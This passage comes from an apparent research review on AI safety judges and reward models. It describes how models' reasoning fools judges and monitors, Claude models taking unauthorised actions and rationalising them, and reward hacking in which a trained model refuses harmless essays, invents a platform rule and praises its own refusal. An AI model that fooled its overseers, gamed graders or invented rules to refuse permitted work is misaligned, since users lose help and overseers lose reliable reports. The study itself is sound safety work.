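Neither test establishes this, though. Every verdict in the resampling test came after some reasoning, so the 5.08 percent measures how far one attempt at reasoning agrees with another, whereas $\epsilon$ describes how far the verdict after reasoning agrees with the verdict without it. Reasoning could change the judge's verdict in the same way on every attempt, and the attempts would still agree. The probe's average could also stay at 0.67 while individual cases moved in opposite directions. A better test would replace the judge's reasoning with an argument for the other verdict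 and see whether the verdict changed.

Related evidence comes from models that answer requests. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that, before a model had written any visible reasoning, a trained classifier could often predict whether the model would refuse.

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, found that training a guard to reason can improve its judgments even when it gives them without reasoning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on cases, half with written reasoning and half with only a label, so that it could judge with or without reasoning. On standard safety tests, it scored 84.6 with reasoning switched on and 84.7 with it switched off. A version trained only on labels scored 83.2. The examples with reasoning seem to have taught the guard something about harm that it could apply without writing out its reasoning.

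But reasoning clearly moves some verdicts. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) interrupted a guard's reasoning after each token and asked for an immediate verdict. One harmless request was for the script of a 60-second video about making money with AI tools. At first, the guard put the probability that this was unsafe at 9 percent. The probability rose as the guard began to write about vulnerable people and get-rich-quick schemes, and it ended at 99 percent. On average, the probability also rose across the other false alarms.

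Chegini and colleagues chose these cases, all false alarms, because the final verdict was wrong, so the cases can't show how often reasoning changes a verdict. They are compatible with what Na found if most verdicts are settled early and a minority depend on what the judge writes. Excuses would matter most in that minority, since a judge hardly needs one to accept a clearly harmless response.

### Mistakes made with near-certainty

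A filter that checks millions of harmless messages has to keep false alarms rare, so developers often raise the probability threshold above which the judge flags a response. Reasoning can make this adjustment much less useful, even when it improves the judge's accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5.

Suppose a judge scores 10 harmful responses and 100 harmless ones, and the developer will accept one false alarm. Without reasoning, the judge scores seven harmful responses and six harmless ones above 0.5. But because the scores are spread out, the developer can raise the threshold to 0.8 and catch five harmful responses with only one false alarm.

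With reasoning, the judge does better at a threshold of 0.5, flagging eight harmful responses and only four harmless ones. But it gives all twelve a score of 0.99. No threshold separates the correct flags from the false ones, so the developer can meet the limit only by flagging nothing.

Chegini and colleagues saw this pattern in several judges: general models they prompted to reason, reasoning models whose reasoning they could suppress, and a Llama model they had trained on the GuardReasoner data. The table gives percentages for safety tests. "Harm found" is the share of harmful items the judge catches when it may flag at most 1 percent of the harmless ones.

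| Judge | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Harm found without reasoning | Harm found with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 80.0 | 77.7 | 31.8 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on reasoning | 76.9 | 80.6 | 40.0 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompted | 80.5 | 81.8 | 36.1 | 24.1 |
| QwQ-32B, built to reason | 80.4 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version), built to reason | 81.9 | 80.2 | 39.9 | 22.3 |

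Reasoning raised the trained Llama's accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but partly because training had made it less accurate without reasoning. Its accuracy with reasoning was only 0.6 points higher than that of the untrained model giving labels directly, which is close to Na's finding of no difference. Reasoning also slightly reduced the share of harm the untrained model found, and training made that loss large. Na saw a similar gap at the 1 percent limit, where LeanGuard found 44.8 percent of harm and a reasoning guard found 10.1 percent, though those two judges also differed in architecture.

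Extreme scores could also hide a judge's mistakes. Lee and colleagues send low-confidence cases to a stronger judge, which works only if the first judge is unsure when it is wrong. With reasoning, the trained Llama's scores clustered near 0 and near 1. If it talked itself into accepting a harmful response, it might give the response a score near 0 and the case would never reach the stronger judge. Nobody has yet confirmed this, because Chegini and colleagues traced how confidence grew in false alarms, not in misses.

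Chegini and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90 percent certain raised the share of harm it found on one dataset from 21.5 to 40.1 percent, although judges without reasoning generally remained ahead at the strict limit. Averaging a judge's scores with and without reasoning worked better. On a related task, detecting answers that their source documents don't support, averaging brought QwQ-32B to 58.0 percent at the strict limit, compared with 51.8 percent without reasoning and 39.2 percent with it. It also kept the accuracy gained from reasoning. They didn't report the same test for safety.

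### When a nudge becomes part of the reasoning

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) examined what models write when they give in to pressure. Nine models answered factual and moral questions with two options each. A note above the question claimed that experts or a majority favoured one option, without saying why. The models answered either directly or after one or two sentences of reasoning.

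On moral questions, a strong misleading note made models abandon a correct answer 37.1 percent of the time when they answered directly and 50.7 percent when they reasoned. With reasoning, helpful notes also corrected 51.0 percent of wrong answers, up from 36.8 percent. So reasoning made the models more responsive to the notes but no better at telling good advice from bad.

The average overstates the effect for most models. The smallest, a Llama with one billion parameters, gave in to misleading notes 11.5 percent of the time without reasoning and 90.7 percent with it. Excluding that model, the average rises only from about 40 to 46 percent, and three models gave in less often when they reasoned. GPT-4o's rate still rose from 13.1 to 34.1 percent, and longer reasoning made it more likely to give in. Under claims of expert support, it gave in 10 percent of the time with no reasoning, 32 percent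 with brief reasoning and 56 percent with no limit on length.

Kim and Flanigan then had GPT-4o-mini classify 500 pieces of reasoning from cases where a model had given up a correct answer. The nudge had entered the reasoning in 81.6 percent of cases on moral questions and 62.8 percent on factual ones. In one example, a model considering whether someone ought to stay up late to help a boss reasoned that this was "commonly accepted in professional settings" and therefore morally acceptable. The model had turned the majority claim into a premise about social norms, which a reader who hadn't seen the note could easily take for the model's own view.

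In most of the remaining cases, the model reasoned to the correct answer and then gave the other one. This happened in 34.8 percent of the factual cases and 16.0 percent of the moral ones. One model explained that turning up the volume changes the amplitude of a sound wave and not its frequency, rejected option B on those grounds, and answered B. Its reasoning can't have caused that answer. Where the nudge did enter the reasoning, the classification can't show whether it persuaded the model there or the model had already decided to follow it and then wrote a justification.

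The moral results are also weak because, without any note, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3 percent of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. Many of the correct answers they gave up were therefore probably lucky. The contrast is still relevant to safety judges, which face both kinds of question. In Mia's case, the judge has to decide the factual question of whether her story contains four working instructions, and then whether a drama class excuses them. The second question is closer to a moral one, so the judge has less to check a framing against.

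### Phrases that sound like reasoning

A response can also influence a judge by imitating the way judges reason. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* tested this by placing the words "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two answers that a judge was comparing. Judges built to reason became more likely to choose the second answer. The paper suggests that these models learned from examples in which a conclusion follows deliberation, so they treat whatever comes after apparent deliberation as a conclusion. DeepSeek-V3, which wasn't built to reason, shifted in the same way, perhaps because it shares training data with DeepSeek-R1.

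Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) followed this up with 17 models in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*. They put the correct answer first, the wrong one second, and a phrase such as "Let me think" in between. Accuracy fell by 10 to 15 percent on the most vulnerable sets of questions about human preferences, and usually by 2 to 9 percent on factual questions. Models not built to reason kept their original choice about 10 percent more often than reasoning models of similar size. OpenAI's o1 lost little accuracy on factual questions, but its accuracy on preference questions fell from 79 to 65 percent.

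They also added longer passages of fake reasoning in favour of the wrong answer. A bare assertion that most experts agreed misled the models more than a worked argument or imitated reflection. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B copied parts of these passages into their own reasoning almost word for word, including "Many experts believe A is better". On factual questions, however, the reasoning models resisted this kind of text better than the other models.

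Warnings had mixed results. Telling models to put logic before surface cues, or to reflect on their own reasoning, raised accuracy on chemistry questions by up to 10 percent. The same advice did little on preference questions, where self-reflection lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by as much as 8 percent.

These experiments compared pairs of answers, so a phrase placed between them could favour one over the other. A safety judge usually reads a single response, and the danger seems smaller in that case. When Zhou and colleagues attached mock safety reasoning to harmful answers, very few verdicts changed.

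### Task, size and training

Much of the disagreement between these results comes from differences in the tasks. Reasoning adds little when a judge has to recognise a familiar harm, but more when it has to apply rules it hasn't seen before. Using the same base model and training cases, Sreedhar and colleagues found that reasoning raised the score from 83.2 to 84.1 on standard safety tests and from 84.5 to 87.8 on custom rules. Nearly all of the gain on custom rules came from a test whose rules sometimes contradict ordinary safety standards, for instance by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a film. A single sentence of reasoning was enough for the standard tests, but it produced only about a quarter of the gain on custom rules.

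Developers face a tradeoff because reasoning helps a judge most on rules with exceptions, which also give it the most ways to justify accepting a harmful response.

Model size also matters, at least among small models. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had three sizes of Qwen3 choose the better of two responses, with reasoning on or off. They also tested the models with reasoning off and a written rubric. The safety rubric described what a proper refusal includes and penalised hedging and needless refusals. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on safety questions.

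| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Rubric, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.8 | 48.1 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.6 | 71.7 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.2 | 87.7 | 95.3 |

The smallest model did no better than guessing under any condition. Only the largest gained noticeably from reasoning, and it gained three times as much from the rubric. Reasoning first raised that model's accuracy on general reasoning questions from 77.1 to 96.1 percent, so its small gain on safety wasn't due to poor reasoning ability. A larger model doesn't necessarily gain more, since QwQ-32B's accuracy on safety hardly changed with reasoning.

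Training a model to reason also has different effects from telling it to. Telling Llama Guard to reflect did not help, and telling ordinary models to reason briefly made most of them more likely to follow a nudge. Models trained to reason have better resisted claims of majority support. When Jayarao and colleagues told Qwen3-4B that 90 percent of people preferred one response, it kept 93.7 percent of its safety choices with reasoning and 90.3 percent without. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, DeepSeek-R1 lost less accuracy to false majority claims than DeepSeek-V3 on all four sets of preference questions. Wang and colleagues found a narrower weakness. Training a model to reason may teach it to discount popularity but also to trust text that looks like reasoning.

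The most useful experiment on excuses in harmful responses would attach the same fictional, educational and authorisation claims to the same answers, then run one judge on them with its reasoning on and off. None of these researchers did that. Until someone does, the rubric results are a reason for developers to write down how the judge should treat each kind of claim before they have it reason at greater length.

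## Justifications from a trained model that persuade its judge

A judge that reads the trained model's chain of thought receives both the response and an argument for it. The model may have produced that argument while working out its answer, so nobody has to write a separate justification for the judge. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Nikolaus Howe and Micah Carroll tested whether such arguments can change a judge's verdict.

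### Training a model to do one thing and telling it to do another

Developers sometimes find that training has given a model a bad habit, such as flattering users, and add instructions telling it to stop. Howe and Carroll created an extreme version of this conflict in five settings. They rewarded a small open model, Llama 3 8B, for one kind of behaviour, then gave it written principles that required the opposite.

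| Prompts | Rewarded in training | Demanded by the principles |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests from HarmBench | Complying | Avoiding harm |
| A safe option or a gamble | Choosing the gamble | Choosing the safe option |
| A safe option or a gamble | Choosing the safe option | Choosing the gamble |
| A reward now or a larger one later | Choosing the reward now | Choosing the larger reward |
| A reward now or a larger one later | Choosing the larger reward | Choosing the reward now |

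In each round of training, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, reasoning before it answered. Howe and Carroll scored all 16, then trained the model to make responses like the highest-scoring one more likely and responses like the lowest-scoring one less likely. Within ten rounds, the models usually reached the maximum score.

In the four choice settings, a response scored 1 for recommending the rewarded option and 0 otherwise. In the HarmBench setting, another copy of Llama rated how fully each response complied, from 1 for a refusal to 10 for full compliance. The score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability $p_i$ that the copy gave to each:

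$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,p_i$$

The trained models then answered about 60 new prompts in each setting, this time with the principles provided. As training progressed, they followed the principles less often and argued harder that they were following them. One model reasoned that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would "get people angry", which would raise awareness and lead to change. Models trained on gambles and models trained on safe options both produced such arguments, for opposite choices, so the effect doesn't depend on one option being easier to defend.

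The prompt in the choice settings made rationalisation more likely by asking the model to name the answer it believed correct before going through the principles. Howe and Carroll reply that the model writes everything in a single response, with the principles already in its prompt. They also tried a stricter prompt that simply told the model to follow the principles. Compliance was higher on average, but in most settings it still fell during training while motivated reasoning rose.

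### Scoring the reasoning

To measure motivated reasoning, Howe and Carroll gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the principles, the prompt and the model's reasoning. They explained what motivated reasoning is, listed signs such as logical jumps and vague statements, and asked it to score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). They had first tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but both refused to score most of the HarmBench responses.

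One of the two researchers then rated 50 examples on the same scale. The scores matched Gemini's exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two raters always agree, was 0.80 when scores of 3 or more counted as motivated. That is good agreement, but the only human rater was an author. All 50 examples also came from a late round of training in one setting, where the model had learned to take the immediate reward, so the check doesn't measure how well Gemini scored the reasoning about harmful requests.

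### The same answer with and without its reasoning

The judge in the main comparison was Llama 3 8B without the new training. It judged each answer twice, once with only the principles and the answer, and once with the reasoning as well. Howe and Carroll counted the answers that broke the principles and that the judge flagged without the reasoning but approved with it.

In one published example, the principles asked for the option with the greatest long-term benefit, and the model chose the immediate reward. Without the model's reasoning, the choice plainly conflicts with the principles. But the model had also written that it might not need the later reward in a year and that the immediate offer met its current needs. After reading this, the judge wrote that a certain benefit now could be worth more in the long run than a larger, uncertain one later. It called the model's choice a reasonable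 interpretation of the principles and approved it. The judge had treated the model's speculation about next year as a fact about the offer, much as the majority claims in Kim and Flanigan's experiment were treated as premises.

The number of such cases rose over training in all five settings. Training rewarded the models only for compliance or a particular choice, so they had no incentive to persuade this judge. A model rewarded by the judge it deceives would be under pressure to become more persuasive.

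The rising numbers don't prove that the arguments became more convincing. The models broke the principles more often as training went on, so even a judge that excused a constant share of violations would have excused more of them. The count of excused violations also leaves out any that the judge caught only because it saw the reasoning, so it doesn't measure the net effect of showing the judge the reasoning.

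The judge's instructions probably explain part of the result too. Under them, the judge had to look for a reasonable, good-faith effort to apply the principles, not decide whether the choice was objectively correct. They also included two sample judgements about an assistant that took an immediate reward against its principles. The sample judge approves the choice when the assistant argues that having the reward now would lead to better decisions, and condemns it when the assistant says only that it needs something "right now". A judge that learned from these samples would pass or fail the same choice depending on the argument, so in some of the counted cases Llama may have been applying a lenient standard correctly. Instructing the judge to decide only whether the answer complied would be a better test of persuasion.

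Howe and Carroll's findings are also limited because they trained one small model, apparently once per setting, and every training example rewarded behaviour that the principles forbade. They doubt that a leading developer would train on such data and ask whether a dataset with 5 percent bad examples would have a proportionate effect or none.

### A stronger judge

When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite replaced Llama as the judge, the model's reasoning changed a correct verdict in at most 2 of 60 cases, however long the model had trained. Howe and Carroll reply that developers usually monitor large models with smaller ones, because a large judge is too slow and expensive to check everything. A small judge also wouldn't pass a case to a larger one once the model's argument had convinced it.

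The objection about cost is weaker than it sounds, since Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family. A more serious problem is that Flash-Lite was judging a much weaker model, so the result doesn't show that it could resist arguments from a model at least as capable as itself.

Persuasive reasoning has also misled larger judges. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) describes two AI agents that completed nearly the same share of their tasks, but only one wrote confident, manipulative reasoning. GPT-4o, which saw the agents' actions, reasoning and screenshots, overestimated the manipulative agent's success rate by 22.9 percentage points, and another judge, GLM-4.1V, overestimated it by 19.6 points. Because a change in reasoning style can also change an agent's actions, the researchers then ran a test that kept the actions fixed.

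*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that checking a chain of reasoning is usually harder than checking the answer, because the judge has to verify every step. A judge that has trouble checking the answer is therefore unlikely to assess the reasoning reliably. Llama's errors were worse in one respect, because it had first judged the answer correctly and then changed its verdict.

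### Reasoning that is honest and still misleading

Researchers often ask whether a model's chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Howe and Carroll distinguish this problem from motivated reasoning. Suppose the homework assistant has learned to please pupils and writes that the pupil is surely preparing a play. Its reasoning is faithful but still motivated if that thought leads it to give Mia's four settings, and unfaithful if it would have given them anyway.

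A bad argument in a model's chain of thought can help cause a bad answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences into models' reasoning as though the models had written them. One sentence gave the model's hatred of humans as a reason to avoid mentioning Einstein, while another gave a more plausible reason. Across 45,000 samples from three models, the insertions reliably changed the answers.

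The two problems overlap in practice. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, count reasoning as unfaithful when it justifies an answer the model had already settled on, and some of Howe and Carroll's examples may fit that description. But even if a model's reasoning were perfectly faithful, its developer would still need a judge that could recognise a bad argument. Davies and Bearman list this as a separate requirement, and note that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor without any attempt to deceive it.

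Motivated reasoning also occurs in much larger models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* names it as one of two alignment problems behind 2026 incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. In some tests, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. According to TechSpot, the model explained away evidence that the environment was real. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the model's reasoning also persuaded a monitor.

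### Judging the answer alone

The simplest protection is to hide the reasoning from the judge. OpenAI did this for the deliberative alignment judge during reinforcement learning. Hiding the reasoning would remove every error that Howe and Carroll counted, because in each of those cases the judge was correct when given only the answer.

How much evidence a judge loses by not seeing the reasoning depends on what it has to decide. The response alone is usually enough to tell whether it contains harmful instructions. Mia's four settings, for example, work regardless of what the assistant thought about drama classes. But when the judge has to decide what an agent is trying to do, the agent's actions may look innocent and its reasoning may be the only warning.

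In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), monitors that read an agent's reasoning caught some cases in which the agent mentioned a hidden task there but left no trace of it in its actions. The main results still come from monitors that saw only actions, because reasoning may be unavailable or unfaithful. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found much lower detection when monitors saw only the final answer. In several examples, a small model's reasoning openly linked its answer to a hint in the prompt, but the answer left the link out.

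Withholding the reasoning from judges could be a large loss for companies that monitor agents. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI thinks its chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would probably have caught its agents hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. But they also quote OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6 Astra model shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. If that trend continues, judges will lose less when the reasoning is withheld, because it will contain less useful information.

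Developers could have the judge rule on the answer first and then use the reasoning only to look for further violations. The reasoning could then change a verdict from "safe" to "unsafe" but never the reverse, so an excuse in it would have no effect. This would cause more false alarms, since the judge might flag a model that considers a harmful plan before rejecting it. Developers could also have the judge rate each answer with and without the reasoning, and send disagreements to a stronger judge. The stronger judge would then see every case in Howe and Carroll's count, but not the violations that the small judge missed both times.

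### Rewarding safe reasoning

Developers can also try to change the model's reasoning. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) argue that a model rewarded only for safe answers can still reason towards harm and then refuse. They call any mismatch between the safety of the reasoning and the safety of the answer "deceptive", although it need not involve intent to deceive.

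Their method, SARA, gives half the reward for the answer and half for the reasoning. For a harmful prompt, the reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{cot}}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{ans}}$$

where $R_{\text{cot}}$ and $R_{\text{ans}}$ are safety scores from 0 to 1 for the reasoning and the answer, $N$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the number of sentences before the first that recognises the harm. If no sentence does, $k$ equals $N$ and the reasoning earns nothing.

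If the reasoning has ten sentences and both safety scores are 1, the reward is 0.9 when the model recognises the harm in the third sentence, 0.6 when it does so in the ninth, and 0.5 when it never does. A sentence counts only if the model uses that recognition to refuse, stop or redirect. A model gets no credit for noting the danger if it then finds a reason to carry on. This rule is meant to discourage motivated reasoning. For harmless prompts, the model earns reward for being helpful.

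The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In the attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's reasoning as though the model had already started planning to help. "Harm recognised" is the percentage of responses whose reasoning contains at least one sentence that counts as recognising harm.

| What training rewarded | Harm recognised, under attack | Safe answers, under attack | Harm recognised, ordinary prompts | Safe answers, ordinary prompts |
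|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.4 | 87.9 | 56.6 | 79.8 |
| Safe answers | 57.8 | 99.4 | 71.0 | 98.8 |
| Safe reasoning | 64.2 | 99.4 | 65.4 | 97.4 |
| Early recognition of harm | 71.6 | 93.3 | 71.4 | 87.4 |
| SARA, which combines all three | 75.1 | 97.4 | 72.8 | 95.4 |

SARA clearly improved the reasoning under attack, but on ordinary prompts it did little better than rewarding safe answers alone. It also gave 23 unsafe answers to the 500 ordinary prompts, compared with 6 under the simpler reward. The Wayne State researchers present this nearly fourfold increase as a modest trade-off, even though the answers are the part users see. The SARA model was, however, much less likely to refuse harmless requests that looked dangerous.

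The same judge rewarded recognition in training and measured it afterwards, so the model might have learned what scores well with that judge in particular. Two reference judges found similar gains under attack, of 15.3 and 18.2 percentage points over the answer-only reward, compared with 17.3 from the original judge. On ordinary prompts, one of them scored the answer-only model slightly higher. Human raters agreed with the original judge on 93 of 100 pieces of reasoning, though these apparently came from a model that hadn't yet been trained with SARA.

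None of these checks can show whether a model's answer depends on the sentence in which it recognises harm. A model could learn to open with a stock warning because it earns reward, and every judge would count the warning as recognition. Results from the model rewarded only for early recognition give some reason for concern. On ordinary prompts, it recognised harm about as often as the model rewarded for safe answers, but 12.6 percent of its answers were unsafe, compared with 1.2 percent of the other model's. Researchers could test for stock warnings by deleting or reversing the sentence and checking whether the answer changes.

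Like deliberative alignment, SARA risks teaching a model to conceal its reasons, because it lowers the reward for unsafe reasoning even when the answer is safe. It also penalises a model for openly considering a harmful plan for several sentences before rejecting it, although a monitor may need to see that reasoning.

A model needs some control over what goes into its reasoning to hide its reasons. The small models trained with SARA may not have much, but newer models may have more. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra substantially better at controlling its chain of thought than its predecessors, while Google DeepMind found no such increase in Gemini 4 Argon. Rewarding safe-looking reasoning would give a model with this control an incentive to hide its reasons, though it might not do so.

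Rewarding a model for reasoning that is informative to a monitor avoids part of this problem, because the model doesn't lose reward when its reasoning reveals something bad. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) tests this approach. On a set of programming problems, the share of target cases that a monitor detected rose from 1.4 to 37.4 percent. The gains on science questions were small, from 3.48 to 3.65 on a four-point scale. Such training could make it easier for a judge to spot an excuse, but the judge would still have to reject it.

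## A trained model that invents rules to win over a reasoning judge

In March 2026, researchers at Meta and Yale published an experiment that rewarded models according to a judge's score, whereas the trained models in Howe and Carroll's experiment gained nothing by persuading a judge. One of the Meta and Yale models learned to refuse harmless requests, make up a rule that forbade them, and praise its own refusal. These responses earned very high scores, even from a much larger reasoning judge whose scores were not used as rewards.

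### Small judges that copy a large one

To detect reward hacking, researchers need to know how good a response really is. That is difficult with essays or advice, which have no answer key. The Meta and Yale researchers therefore used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model that reasons before it answers, as their standard. They trained much smaller Qwen3 models to give the same scores as gpt-oss-120b and used these small judges to reward other models. Then gpt-oss-120b scored the results as the reference judge. This design can't reveal a mistake that gpt-oss-120b shares with the small judges.

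The judges scored each response with a whole number from 0 to 9. Their instructions put most weight on whether the response did what the user asked, with nothing missing or added, and then listed qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness. After seeing in their first trials that some responses were crafted to win a high score, the researchers also instructed the judges to mark such responses down heavily.

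The non-reasoning judges had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and learned to give a score directly. The reasoning judges had up to 8 billion. They first learned to reproduce reasoning written by gpt-oss-120b, a step called distillation, and were then rewarded, using GRPO, for agreeing with that model's scores. The researchers used the finished judges to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, again with GRPO.

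### Collapse under one kind of judge, success under the other

Most models trained on non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that rewarded them. By the end of training, gpt-oss-120b rated all of them badly. A larger judge delayed the collapse and let the model reach a higher peak first, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

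Models trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also approached the maximum score, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Models trained with the smallest reasoning judge did less well. They peaked higher than models trained with the non-reasoning judge of the same size, then got worse. An ordinary Qwen3-4B judge that reasoned but hadn't learned from gpt-oss-120b produced little improvement, so reasoning alone wasn't enough.

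Without reading the responses, a developer would have taken the sharp rise for a success.

### A refusal that comes with its own assessment

The researchers inspected 100 responses from the Llama model trained on the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. In the published example, a user asked for a short essay about personal habits. The model declined, saying that the platform's rules didn't allow it to write essays. It then marked the end of its response and continued as though someone else were assessing it, saying that the refusal was correct. It set out the supposed rule, which forbade exactly what the user had asked for, and repeated that the request broke it.

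In its written reasoning, the judge, gpt-oss-120b, first stated that the rules disallowed the essay and concluded that the refusal was right. It later returned to the instruction that a response should do what the user asked, but set that instruction aside because the essay was disallowed. Finally, it checked for manipulation, found no adversarial content, and gave a 9.

The rule appeared only in the response, and markers in the judge's prompt showed where the response began and ended. The judge could have caught the trick by checking where the rule came from, but it treated a claim in the response as a fact about the task.

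The reference judge may have been especially vulnerable to this trick. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that the model's chain of thought can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect OpenAI's standard safety policies. A model that sometimes reasons from rules that don't exist might be less likely to question a made-up rule in a response. The small reasoning judges learned from the reference judge's reasoning and may have picked up the same habit. That would explain why a trick that worked on them also worked on the reference judge, but nobody has tested this explanation.

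### Why the trick took so long to appear

A refusal to write a harmless essay would normally score badly. The model probably had to combine the refusal with an invented rule and some praise to raise its score, and that combination must have been rare at first. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) accounts for such rarity by considering how often a model already produces an exploit.

An experiment at Tsinghua University supports this explanation. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known bias in a judge to see when a model discovered it. The reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 if a second judge detected the chosen feature. Qwen3-4B took about 478 steps to start exploiting a bias toward self-praise on an instruction-following task, and about 116 to start exploiting a preference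 for particular words.

Early in training, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in failed ones. The ordinary part of the reward therefore discouraged self-praise until the model found a way to collect the bonus. The Llama model at Meta also had to learn a needless refusal and an invented rule, with no planted bonus to guide it, so its longer delay is unsurprising. However, the step counts come from different set-ups and aren't directly comparable.

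### Other judges fall for it too

The Meta and Yale researchers also tested their Llama model on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The judge was GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training and was comparing answers rather than scoring them out of 9. On creative writing, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.6 percent, just above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2 and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4. On the benchmark's harder prompts, which include programming and mathematics, it scored 39.1. The two Qwen models trained in the same way did not do as well.

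The researchers changed the format, content and structure of the judge's prompt, described this particular trick, and put rules against the trick in the system message, which OpenAI trains its models to prioritize. They say gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect the pattern, but don't report how its scores changed with each version. Warning a judge about manipulation evidently does little if the judge mistakes the manipulation for information about the task.

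A benchmark graded by a language model can fail to show the damage from a much cruder trick, self-praise. After Qwen3-4B learned to praise itself in the Tsinghua experiment, it scored 23.7 on a strict test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the planted bias. But on Arena-Hard, which a language model grades, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. Arena-Hard did show a small loss when Wang and colleagues trained on medical questions instead.

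The same thing happens in mathematics, where researchers can check the answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school maths problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20 percent. Judges from other companies also became more likely to accept the wrong answers. A panel of three judges from different model families unanimously accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers, up from 44 percent before training. Zhou kept the model's accuracy low by not letting it reason. The gap between the shares of accepted and correct answers was much smaller when the model could reason and was usually right.

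The Meta and Yale researchers suggest combining several judges as one possible defence. Zhou's panel is a reason to expect less from that.

### Agreement on a test set and behaviour in training

Before using a judge in training, developers usually check how often it agrees with people or with a better judge on a fixed set of responses. The Meta and Yale experiment shows that this check can be a poor guide to the results of training. The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and gpt-oss-120b's ratings of the models trained with that judge.

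| Judge | Agreement | Rating of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, without distillation | 85.1 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning, without distillation | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.9 | Worse than with medium effort |
| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort |
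| 4B, distilled, high effort | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8B, distilled, high effort | 89.3 | Very high |

A developer who picked the judge with the highest agreement would have chosen the non-reasoning judge with rubrics, and the models trained with it collapsed. The rubrics, lists of criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each instruction, raised the agreement of an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.7 to 60.9 but made no real difference in training. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges were less than a point apart in agreement, yet the models trained with them ended up at opposite extremes. As with reasoning guards on fixed safety tests, agreement measures how a judge handles the kinds of response already in the test, and training keeps producing new kinds.

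Fixed tests still have some value, however. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on maths problems against several non-reasoning judges, for a total of 12 model-judge pairs. Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones at the start were fooled less by the end (rank correlation −0.69). That is a fairly strong link, but with so few pairs the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.94 to −0.14.

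The judges in that experiment also differed widely in quality, with a 68 to 89 percent chance of ranking a right solution above a wrong one. A fixed test like this can probably rule out a poor judge, but it is much less useful for choosing between good ones. One judge from the Llama family and one from the OLMo family scored 84 and 83 percent. After training against them, the same small model had won over the Llama judge on about 67 percent of the wrong answers that judge would once have rejected, and the OLMo judge on about 85 percent.

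### What distillation and effort changed

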